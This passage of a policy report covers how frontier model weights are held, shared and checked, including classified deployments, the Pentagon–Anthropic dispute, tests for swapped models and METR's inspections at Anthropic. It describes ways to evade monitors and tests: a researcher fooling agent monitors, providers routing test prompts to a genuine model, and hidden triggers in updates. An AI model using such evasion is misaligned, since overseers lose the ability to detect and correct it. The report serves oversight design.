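Governments kept proposing similar systems. In response, eleven leading cryptographers and security experts, including Abelson and Anderson, wrote *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* (1998). They concluded that the costs and risks were "very substantial" (quoted in Living Internet's *Encryption Key Recovery Systems*), especially at the scale law enforcement wanted. They put the burden of proof on the advocates of key recovery.

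The objection about scale applies less to a reserve copy of a model. Clipper would have required the agencies to protect keys for every device sold and repeatedly release them in secret. A reserve has one key at a time and a handful of holders, and with luck it will never be opened. But that key protects something far more valuable than a telephone call, and whoever wants the extra copy still bears the burden of proof. A reserve could also easily repeat one of Clipper's flaws. Both escrow agencies belonged to the executive branch, so a president who wanted to abuse the system would have had authority over both. Splitting a key between two ministries protects a model against a thief or a corrupt official, but not against the government those ministries belong to.

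Nuclear weapons offer a more successful precedent. Around 1960 Britain hosted American Thor missiles that needed two keys. A British officer's key started the launch, and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so neither government could use the missiles alone. Requiring both keys suited a weapon whose unauthorised use was the greatest fear, and it would suit approval of exports for the same reason. It is a poor model for an emergency reserve, which has to work when one party is missing.

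The arrangement also relied on physical facts that do not apply to weights. Each missile was a single large object that nobody could copy like a file, and officers from both countries were beside it, so an American officer could see whether the warhead was still there. A developer whose weights are in a government building cannot tell by looking whether someone has copied them.

### Chips that enforce several parties' rules

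*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the rules into AI chips by enclosing each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks everything going in and out. If someone opened the case, the device would erase its secrets and could also destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

The second processor could encrypt a model's weights before they left the case, so that only other approved devices could read them. A foreign government could then run a developer's model on its own premises and keep its questions private, but could not copy the weights or remove the safeguards. The devices could also require licences signed by all or most of a group of governments. Owners might have to install an update every three months to keep the devices running.

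A group's power to change the rules would need careful limits. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) would allow a change only if enough of the parties named in advance approved it, but notes that a change could also alter the rules for making later changes. A majority could therefore vote to remove a minority's veto unless the design prevents it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) concedes that a country that makes its own chips could also leave the arrangement gradually by producing ordinary ones, though the other countries would have some time to react.

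The chip cannot distinguish harmful uses of a model's answers from legitimate ones. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model searching for software flaws, which performs the same calculation whether the user plans to repair the flaws or exploit them. They are confident that some version of the device is feasible, but say that strong physical security could take several years to develop. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), which proposes its own design, repeats the finding that most enforcement mechanisms are still policy proposals that engineers could not yet build.

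### What exists for frontier weights

Most of the parts needed for a divided-key system exist separately. Shamir's scheme is decades old and easy to program. Google's product shows that a developer can put a proprietary model on a customer's premises and make it stop when a connection fails. The 2026 trials with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as Trask and colleagues describe them, used joint consent: the enclave ran code only after both sides had approved it. However, the developer supplied the weights without dividing a key.

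No developer is publicly known to have divided the key to a frontier model with a government and a third party. No one has publicly demonstrated an emergency reserve that two of three parties can open, a renewal system that several institutions control, or a frontier model running on chips with the guarantees that Petrie and colleagues propose. Classified versions may exist, but a government should not base its plans on them without seeing one work.

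The reserve is the easiest of these to try, because it needs no new chips. A developer, a government and a third party could encrypt a large model whose weights are already public, divide the key among themselves and store the file for six months. Then, one night without warning, the organisers would tell one holder not to respond and time how long the other two took to get the model running in an enclave. If they needed three days, the military would know not to rely on the reserve for anything more urgent. A failed attempt would put no secret weights at risk, because the model is already public.

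## Running a model on a classified network

A classified network has no link to the developer's servers, so somebody has to carry a copy of the weights inside before anyone there can use the model. The developer can no longer see how people use that copy and may be unable to change it or switch it off. OpenAI delivered a model to a nuclear weapons laboratory this way in 2025. Anthropic's models also ran on the Pentagon's classified networks, and a contract dispute has since brought many of the details into court.

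### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos with armed guards and locked metal briefcases. The briefcases held the weights of o3, a reasoning model OpenAI had released that spring, for installation on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. Keating (2026) reports this in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, a Vox article quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Carrying the weights by hand kept them off the internet, but a thief could have stolen them on the road. The quoted account does not mention encryption, but if OpenAI encrypted the drives and sent the key separately, a thief could not have used the weights.

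Venado has 2,560 of NVIDIA's Grace Hopper chips and was the 19th-fastest supercomputer in the world in August 2025, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). Scientists first used o3 there for general research. Once Venado was on a classified network, researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia could use the model for weapons research, including studies of how plutonium ages. Gary Grider of Los Alamos told Keating that demand was overwhelming from the start and that people came to depend on the model surprisingly fast.

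Accounts differ on when Venado moved. Keating puts the move in August. The laboratory's announcement of 28 August says only that it happened earlier that year, but Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025) had already described it in mid-May. The weights may have spent up to three months on a less isolated machine. It is also unclear how many models the laboratory received. Los Alamos names o3, while the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025) refers to "o-series" models in the plural.

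Neither announcement says who can read the weights. A private contractor, Triad National Security, manages Los Alamos for the government. Unless OpenAI arranged a technical barrier, Triad's administrators could presumably copy the files from Venado's storage, which would make Triad a custodian. The nuclear agency might also be one, if it can order Triad to hand over the files. OpenAI has its own copy, but the announcements don't say whether its staff can access the one on Venado.

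OpenAI had already released GPT-5 by the time Los Alamos announced the installation. The laboratory will need another delivery and another deletion each time it wants a newer model.

### Claude on the Pentagon's networks

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used other companies' platforms to access Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic built for national-security customers. Claude Gov is less likely than the commercial version to refuse to work with classified material. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. These facts were undisputed in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

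Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company could not enforce these limits technically because it could not see what the Pentagon asked the model.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what the government considers essential. Lin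 later pointed out that the second threat implied that Anthropic was vital to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a danger.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Agencies that relied on them, such as the Pentagon, had six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The formal papers, dated 3 March, relied on two laws. A memo that week gave the department's offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

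### Three meanings of a veto

Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, gave the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic wanted an "operational veto" and might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. Michael later said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic had told the department to call whenever it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin found no sign that the company had tried to stop that use, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department that Anthropic did not object to it.

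Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed on 22 April, answered that the company had "no back door or remote kill switch". Once a model was running in a "government-secure enclave" (apparently a closed government system, not a hardware enclave), Anthropic's staff could not log in, see the prompts or send changes. Cleared Anthropic engineers could reach the model only with the department's permission and under its supervision.

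The government soon changed its argument. On 17 March Michael had warned the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. In his next statement, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. The department then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version, and said real-time access was not its true concern.

A government copy would not remove that risk, because the developer trains the model before anyone else receives it. Anthropic cannot patch Claude like ordinary software, so each update is a complete new model, and the cloud companies and the department test it before use. Those tests could still miss a hidden trigger. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands, so changing suppliers would not solve the problem either.

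On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had no real basis for expecting sabotage. The government was likely to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, upholding the designation under the second law by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the opinion cited restrictions built into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The judges were not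 relying on a remote switch.

Lin's order describes one such case. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix this. On a classified network the same problem could last much longer, because the developer would have to supply a different model and the department would have to test it.

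The dispute mixed up three kinds of veto: contract terms, trained refusals and remote switches. A contract can forbid a use, but it does not stop a model that is already running. A model trained to refuse a use can do so on any machine, including one the government owns, until someone retrains it. A remote switch needs a connection or a key that expires. Anthropic had contract terms, some trained refusals and no remote switch. A full copy of the model would let the government remove the refusals only if it had the skill and the legal right to retrain the model.

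OpenAI, which took over much of the work, says it runs the filters on its classified service, which seems to give it more technical control than Anthropic had. Amodei called these protections "safety theater" in a message to employees, though he later apologised for the message's tone. The Pentagon rejected Anthropic, which could not interfere with a running model, because it would not accept the two written limits. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the supplier the Pentagon accepted instead can interfere with a running model.

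On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can exclude the company, but Lin has blocked the wider ban on other agencies using Anthropic.

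### The National Security Agency and Mythos

Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* cites two sources who said that the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 despite the designation. One of them said that other parts of the department were using it too. Axios could not establish what the NSA did with the model. Other organisations with access mostly used it to search their own systems for flaws.

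Parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 in late June after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). An export-control order had restricted Anthropic's most advanced models earlier that month. These events don't show where the NSA's version ran. If it ran on Anthropic's servers or a commercial cloud, closing the accounts would have been enough to end access. If the agency held the weights itself, its supplier would have found it harder to cut off access, but the agency would still have had to obey an order from the White House.

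The February ban also showed how quickly a government can stop using a developer's models. The federal personnel office blocked Claude at once, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models within a week. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had spent a year testing Claude for nuclear risks, issued stop-work orders. Classified military work took much longer, and Vincent reported that about a tenth of it had still not moved off Claude on 10 September, after the 180 days had run out.

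### Who could read the weights

The public record answers this question only in part.

| Case | Developer | Company running the machines | Government agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 at Los Alamos | Has its own copy; access to the one on Venado unknown | Triad: probably, unless a technical barrier prevents it | Not stated |
| Claude on Pentagon networks | Has its own copy; no access to the installed one unless the Pentagon grants it | Cloud company or main contractor: not stated, but likely | Not stated |
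| Mythos at the NSA | Has its own copy | Not stated | Not stated |

The court papers on Claude are the most detailed, but the judges mainly wanted to know whether Anthropic could interfere with the model. According to Lin's order, Anthropic's role was to provide the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. Whoever received it could read the weights unless encryption or an enclave prevented that, and the papers quoted here mention neither. A careful count of custodians would therefore include the cloud company, and the Pentagon too if its own administrators controlled the machines.

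Anthropic's lack of access to the installed copy is good evidence that it could not shut the model down, but it is no evidence that the copy was safe from theft. A developer that cannot see a copy also cannot notice someone stealing it.

### Five ways to host a classified model

The table compares the main options. It assumes that the developer and its usual cloud companies already hold the weights.

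| Arrangement | Custodians added | If the developer stops cooperating | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service run by the developer's cleared staff | None, if it owns the site or uses an existing cloud partner | The service probably stops | Filters, updates and shutdown |
| Classified region run by a cloud company | None if the company already holds the weights, but one more site | The installed version keeps running | Trained refusals and the supply of new versions |
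| Sealed machine with expiring keys | None in principle; the host, if it can break the seal | The model stops when the key expires | Renewal, and any filters inside the machine |
| Government copy of an older model | One, holding a less valuable file | The model keeps running but falls further behind | Nothing, except refusals that nobody has removed |
| Government copy of the newest model | One, or more with contractors | The model keeps running until it is out of date | The same as for an older model |

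The best choice for most work is a classified cloud region, which is a closed group of data centres that a cloud company runs for government secrets. In the earlier example, a developer and two cloud companies had a combined 5.9% yearly chance of losing the weights. If one of the cloud companies opens a classified site with a separate 1% yearly risk, the total rises to 6.8%. Giving the weights to an agency with a 2% risk instead would raise it to 7.8%. The classified site's lower risk is an assumption, made because the company already knows how to run the model and the site should have strict security and vetting.

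The Claude case suggests that this kind of hosting also gives the government more continuity than it may expect. Some classified work continued on Claude for more than six months, even though Anthropic was suing the department. Anthropic had offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost, with help from its engineers, for as long as the transition took and the government permitted. A government should not have to rely on goodwill, so the contract can give it the right to keep using the installed version for a year after either side ends the agreement, which would have been more than enough time for this transition.

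If Claude had run on a sealed machine that needed a new key every 30 days, Anthropic would have had to renew the key at least six times during the 195 days of the dispute from 27 February to 10 September. That would have given the company the kind of veto that Michael feared in his memo. Expiring keys suit a government that is more worried about theft than about losing service, or one that has a second model ready. They also suit short tests, after which the model is supposed to stop working.

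The developer's cleared staff can run a classified service when the agency wants frequent updates and does not mind the staff seeing its prompts. This arrangement gives the developer the most power to interrupt the work. The agency can reduce the risk of interruption by keeping a second supplier's model running on the same network, connected to the same documents and tools.

An older model would probably have been enough for Los Alamos, but OpenAI delivered o3 while it was still new, so the laboratory took on the risk of holding a current model. A copy of the newest model is the hardest to justify because its main advantage over a classified cloud region is that the government can alter it without asking permission.

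### Withdrawing a model and proving deletion

Moving users to another model does not delete the old one. In a March memo, the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products from their systems and purchasing lists. The memo, as described in Lin's order, did not cover weights, backups or proof of deletion. Michael measured progress by the share of work that had moved to other models, so even at 90%, every copy of Claude could still have been on a disk.

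The government, the developer and any cloud company should agree on the following steps before the weights arrive:

1. Record each copy on delivery. The list gives its hash, the drives and machines that hold it, its backups and any version the agency has trained further.
2. Set a shutdown date. The old model stays available for a few weeks after users move, in case the new one fails.
3. Save the evidence. Investigators may need the prompts, answers and risk scores, and the developer should keep the identical version of the model.
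4. Stop the model and clear the machines' memory, which may hold decrypted weights.
5. Destroy every copy of the decryption key, including backups, with two people present.
6. Wipe or destroy the drives on site. A drive that has been connected to a classified network usually cannot leave, so the developer should not expect its briefcases back.
7. Search the network for leftovers. A hash finds only exact copies, so the search should also look for unusually large files and for add-on files from later training.
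8. Sign a record. The agency, the cloud company and a cleared witness from the developer each confirm the hashes, the drives' serial numbers and the date.

Destroying the key is quick and makes encrypted backups unreadable, even those nobody can find. It doesn't affect decrypted copies, so the other steps are still necessary. An agency that has trained the model on secret data also has to delete that version or keep it under a separate agreement.

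No procedure can prove that nobody made an extra copy earlier. The signed record shows what happened to the known copies, and the site's logs and limits on outgoing data make an unknown copy less likely. The developer could also mark the weights it delivers to each site with a unique set of changes, too small to affect the model's answers. If a copy leaked, the mark would show which site it came from. A thief might erase the mark by compressing the weights, so a leaked file without one would not clear anyone.

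A government loses little by deleting a model it may want back, because a willing developer can deliver it again. In the Anthropic case, the Pentagon could delete Claude now and reinstall it if the courts or a new agreement allowed. The government and the developer should try the deletion procedure before a dispute arises. They can do this after the first upgrade, when deleting the old model will show whether anyone kept an accurate list of the copies.

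## Checking the developer between tests

A pre-deployment test examines one version of a model for a few days or weeks. Afterwards the developer may compress the model to save money, train it further or change the filters around it. The developer may also give its own staff a stronger model that it never releases. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) described an internal Anthropic model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, which the company did not plan to release. Between tests, an overseer therefore has to confirm that customers are getting the model it tested and find out what is happening inside the company.

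### Matching the fingerprint

The most direct check compares the hash of the file the servers load with the hash the developer recorded when it set the snapshot aside. If the two match, the servers are running the same weights. A mismatch shows that the weights have changed, but not whether the change is dangerous.

The developer should not be able to replace the recorded hash without being noticed. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a design for public bodies that use AI to assess funding applications. The design puts the hash in a signed public document and stores that document in a log that exposes later changes. The document also contains hashes of the model's instructions and of the software that runs it. A government could use the same format to record the filters and hidden instructions it tested along with the weights.

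Attestation can prove which weights file the servers are using if the service runs in hardware enclaves. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the enclave hashes the weights once at startup and refers to that hash in every later signed statement, so it does not have to reread the file for each request. Moving a whole public service into enclaves would take a lot of work, so a developer could start with the service it sells to government.

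### Comparing answers before and after release

Without enclaves, testers can compare the model's answers with those of a reference copy. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so answers to the same question vary and testers have to compare large sets of them. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) gave models 25 snippets of Wikipedia to continue and collected about ten continuations of each from both a reference copy and the service they were checking. They counted how often two continuations had the same token in the same position. The two models probably differ if continuations match others from the same source noticeably more often than those from the other source.

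With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test typically detected compressed or watermarked models 77.4% of the time. It nearly always detected a swap to an unrelated model, but detected some swaps between closely related models only about 75% of the time. Fine-tuning a model on computer code also changed how it continued Wikipedia articles, and the test detected this more than half the time. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial services that ran Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each check cost less than a dollar.

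A closed model has no published weights to compare with, so the testers need reference answers from the frozen snapshot. They should collect these from the version customers will get, with the same settings, because a helpful-only version would answer differently.

### How many answers the check needs

Testers can check whether a model has changed since the official test by repeating a question that it originally answered "yes" half the time and "no" half the time. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts where two next words are tied like this, because a small change to the model can break the tie. The testers could ask the question 100 times during the official test and 100 times after release. If the model hasn't changed, the percentages of "yes" answers will differ by more than 14 points only about one time in 20, so the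 testers can treat a larger gap as a warning that it may have changed.

If the developer has switched to a model that answers "yes" 70% of the time, the expected gap is 20 points. The measured gap will fall below 14 points by chance a little less than one time in five, so the check detects the swap about 80% of the time.

The developer could make the swap harder to detect by sending only one request in five to the other model. The share of "yes" answers would then rise only from 50% to 54%, and a gap one-fifth as large takes about 25 times as many answers to detect. Testers who repeat the check every week also need a stricter threshold, because one false alarm in 20 checks would mean two or three a year. The table gives the number of answers needed at each stage for the same 80% chance of catching the swap:

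| Requests sent to the other model | One false alarm in 20 checks | One false alarm in 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 215 |
| One in five | 2,550 | 5,500 |

These answers can be one word long, so even the largest number of them is affordable. Testers need fewer answers if they can see next-word probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that the probabilities for a single word can reveal one step of fine-tuning. However, Cai, Shi and colleagues found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that OpenAI's API showed probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens and Anthropic's showed none. A government may have to ask for these probabilities in the access agreement.

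Cai and colleagues also got much weaker results from the test that Gao and colleagues used. On smaller models, it caught compression less than 20% of the time. Asking a model its name is even less useful, because a provider can secretly instruct it to give a different one. A dishonest provider could also recognise the testers' questions and send only those to the genuine model. This would be easy after an official test, since the reference questions would already have passed through the developer's servers.

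The testers can make this harder if the developer keeps the snapshot running after release. They can write new questions and send them to both the snapshot and the public service, reaching the service through customer accounts that do not reveal who owns them. They can still use the old answers to check that the snapshot itself hasn't changed. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a test, tried on 16 models, that can also estimate what share of requests goes to a substitute.

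A warning shows only that something has changed, and the change may be a filter or an announced update. The developer should keep a dated log of changes. If the testers detect a change that is not in the log, they should ask for an explanation and consider repeating the safety tests. A pass on these checks has limits too. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of companies that resell access to models, warns that a pass covers only the questions in the sample and does not certify that the service is faithful.

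### What an overseer can inspect inside the company

An overseer needs access to a company's records and staff to learn how the company uses its models internally, because comparing public answers reveals nothing about a model that only the staff can use.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Training and safety records | Later training, failed tests and changes to safeguards | Nobody may have recorded a problem that nobody looked for |
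| Security audits | Who can get the weights, and which faults remain | The audit may leave out the riskiest systems |
| Incident reports | What went wrong and how long it took to notice | Unnoticed incidents are missing |
| Staff interviews | Doubts and habits that no document mentions | Managers may choose who speaks |
| Internal usage data | How much work models do, and with what permissions | Heavy use may not mean useful work |

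Developers have allowed some inspections of this kind. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Inspectors can also test a safeguard instead of reading about it. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents (METR, 2026). The researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, as they could read a model's written reasoning.

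### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the fullest public example of an inspection without weights. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Governments have reason to ask the same question, because a company that uses its models to help build their successors may reach a dangerous level of capability between two official tests.

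METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free to analyse data. It held about 15 interviews and saw figures on headcount, computing power and staff use of AI. METR's own list of what it saw, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also includes measurements from the main stages of training, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model.

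Anthropic could refuse individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR therefore reached its conclusions about the models without holding their weights or even querying them.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous, and METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other ways of analysing the scores gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute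 was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

Someone who tested only released models could easily have missed the change. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but the unreleased models make a lasting acceleration look more likely.

The staff's own impressions were much more dramatic. In informal polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it may still be compatible with a doubling of overall progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The argument runs as follows:

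- Progress comes from better methods as well as more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
- Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
- New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.

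Cotra calls the result very uncertain. If it is roughly right, a company's staff could be working several times faster well before its models improve twice as fast. Internal usage data might therefore give an overseer an early warning.

### What Anthropic kept back

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say where a redaction mattered and describe in general terms what was missing. The missing material included estimates of progress in training methods and details of possible bottlenecks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers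 cannot check that conclusion because Anthropic redacted the details.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This reason is plausible and would apply to almost any good evidence about research speed. METR's spring report on four companies had few important redactions, probably because its subject was less useful to competitors.

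Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities work. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on that question.

METR's access also let it compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put its central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was accurate about the central estimate but understated the acceleration by omitting how close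 that estimate was to two.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress, if AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The week METR published its review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

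### Whether a government could get the same access

METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks. Repeating it twice a year at five developers would take about 275 person-weeks, or a year's work for six people. The British institute could spare six people, but the American centre has a much smaller budget and would find it harder. Both would also need security specialists and lawyers.

Qualified inspectors may be harder to find than the money to pay them, because anyone who can interpret a developer's training records could probably work for that developer. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague without that conflict to review the person's work. A government could also make inspectors wait a year before joining a company they have inspected.

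METR depended on Anthropic's consent, and it acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. A government inspectorate would need the power to demand original records, make the developer preserve them, choose which employees to interview and penalise false answers. It should also have the final say on what to publish, after hearing the developer's objections. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could obtain the missing evidence once, but regular inspections would require a lasting power.

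Forcing developers to provide evidence could make some of it worse. Employees may speak more freely to a non-profit than to officials who can punish their employer, and a company may write less down if it expects the government to read it. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, a developer might also worry that inspectors would pass what they learned to another department. Rules against such sharing would help, as would letting staff speak to inspectors without their managers present.

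The records could also attract thieves, since they describe the methods that Anthropic wanted to hide from its rivals. Inspectors should read the most sensitive ones on the company's premises and take away only approved notes. A second cleared team, perhaps working for the legislature, could read the same evidence and say publicly whether it agreed, so that the public wouldn't have to rely on one team's judgement.

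### When the developer's records are wrong

An inspector who sees only the developer's records can repeat the developer's mistakes. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR judged the report's evidence inadequate but still agreed that the risk from AI automating research was very low, because its own tests and the lack of public reports of such automation supported that conclusion. Without that outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed.

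A company can also be unaware of a problem. A commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. If an inspector had asked during those months whether the classifiers were working, Anthropic would probably have said yes in good faith.

Written assurances have the same weakness. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a checklist about GPT-5 that OpenAI completed. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. They put the company on record but could not reveal anything it did not know. The same is true of promised repairs. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, found weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. OpenAI said it had patched the ones that affected the live system, but METR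 had not verified this.

Inspectors are more likely to find errors when they compare records that different people keep for different reasons. A cloud company's bills should roughly match the developer's list of training runs. If the incident register is empty for six months but three employees remember incidents, somebody failed to record them. Bills alone could not have replaced the check that Anthropic dropped, because they show how much computing power a company used but not what it was for. Inspectors would also need the job logs, and would have to ask researchers to explain a sample of the jobs they ran.

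A government could choose a past week at random and ask the company for everything it recorded that week about one internal model, including who used it, what permissions it had, which alarms went off and who dealt with them. A company that needs a month to assemble these records probably was not watching the model closely at the time.

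## Giving access a legal basis in the United States

Government testing of frontier models in the United States depends almost entirely on developers' consent, so a developer can usually refuse to hand over records. Officials have relied on voluntary agreements, an executive order and, in June 2026, export controls. Members of Congress have proposed stronger powers.

| Instrument | What the developer must provide | Who decides | What follows a refusal |
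|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Access to models before and after release | The developer and CAISI, by negotiation | No legal penalty |
| Executive Order 14409 | "Access" for up to 30 days, which the order does not define | The developer, once the National Security Agency's director has decided that the model qualifies | No penalty under the order |
| Export controls of June 2026 | Nothing, but it must stop serving the users the controls cover | The Commerce Department | Penalties under export law |
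| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (a bill) | Code, training data and weights, on request | The energy secretary | A ban on deployment and fines of at least $1 million a day |
| AI Kill Switch Act (a bill) | Incident reports and confirmation of a shutdown | The homeland security secretary | Fines of up to $20 million a day |

### CAISI's agreements with five developers

In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release. CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had also renegotiated earlier agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, identifies the renegotiated agreements as those with Anthropic and OpenAI, but Nextgov/FCW described the three newer ones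 as renegotiated too.

The agreements cover testing before release, later assessments and joint research. NIST says that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, which suggests that they decide case by case and that CAISI has no fixed right to such models. The announcement does not mention any transfer of weights or any penalty for a company that withdraws.

Such an agreement is quick to sign but covers only companies that want to take part. Meta and NVIDIA, which also develop frontier models, were not among the five. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements also did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

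### What section 3 of the executive order provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create a classified benchmark for models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting CISA and White House officials. Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

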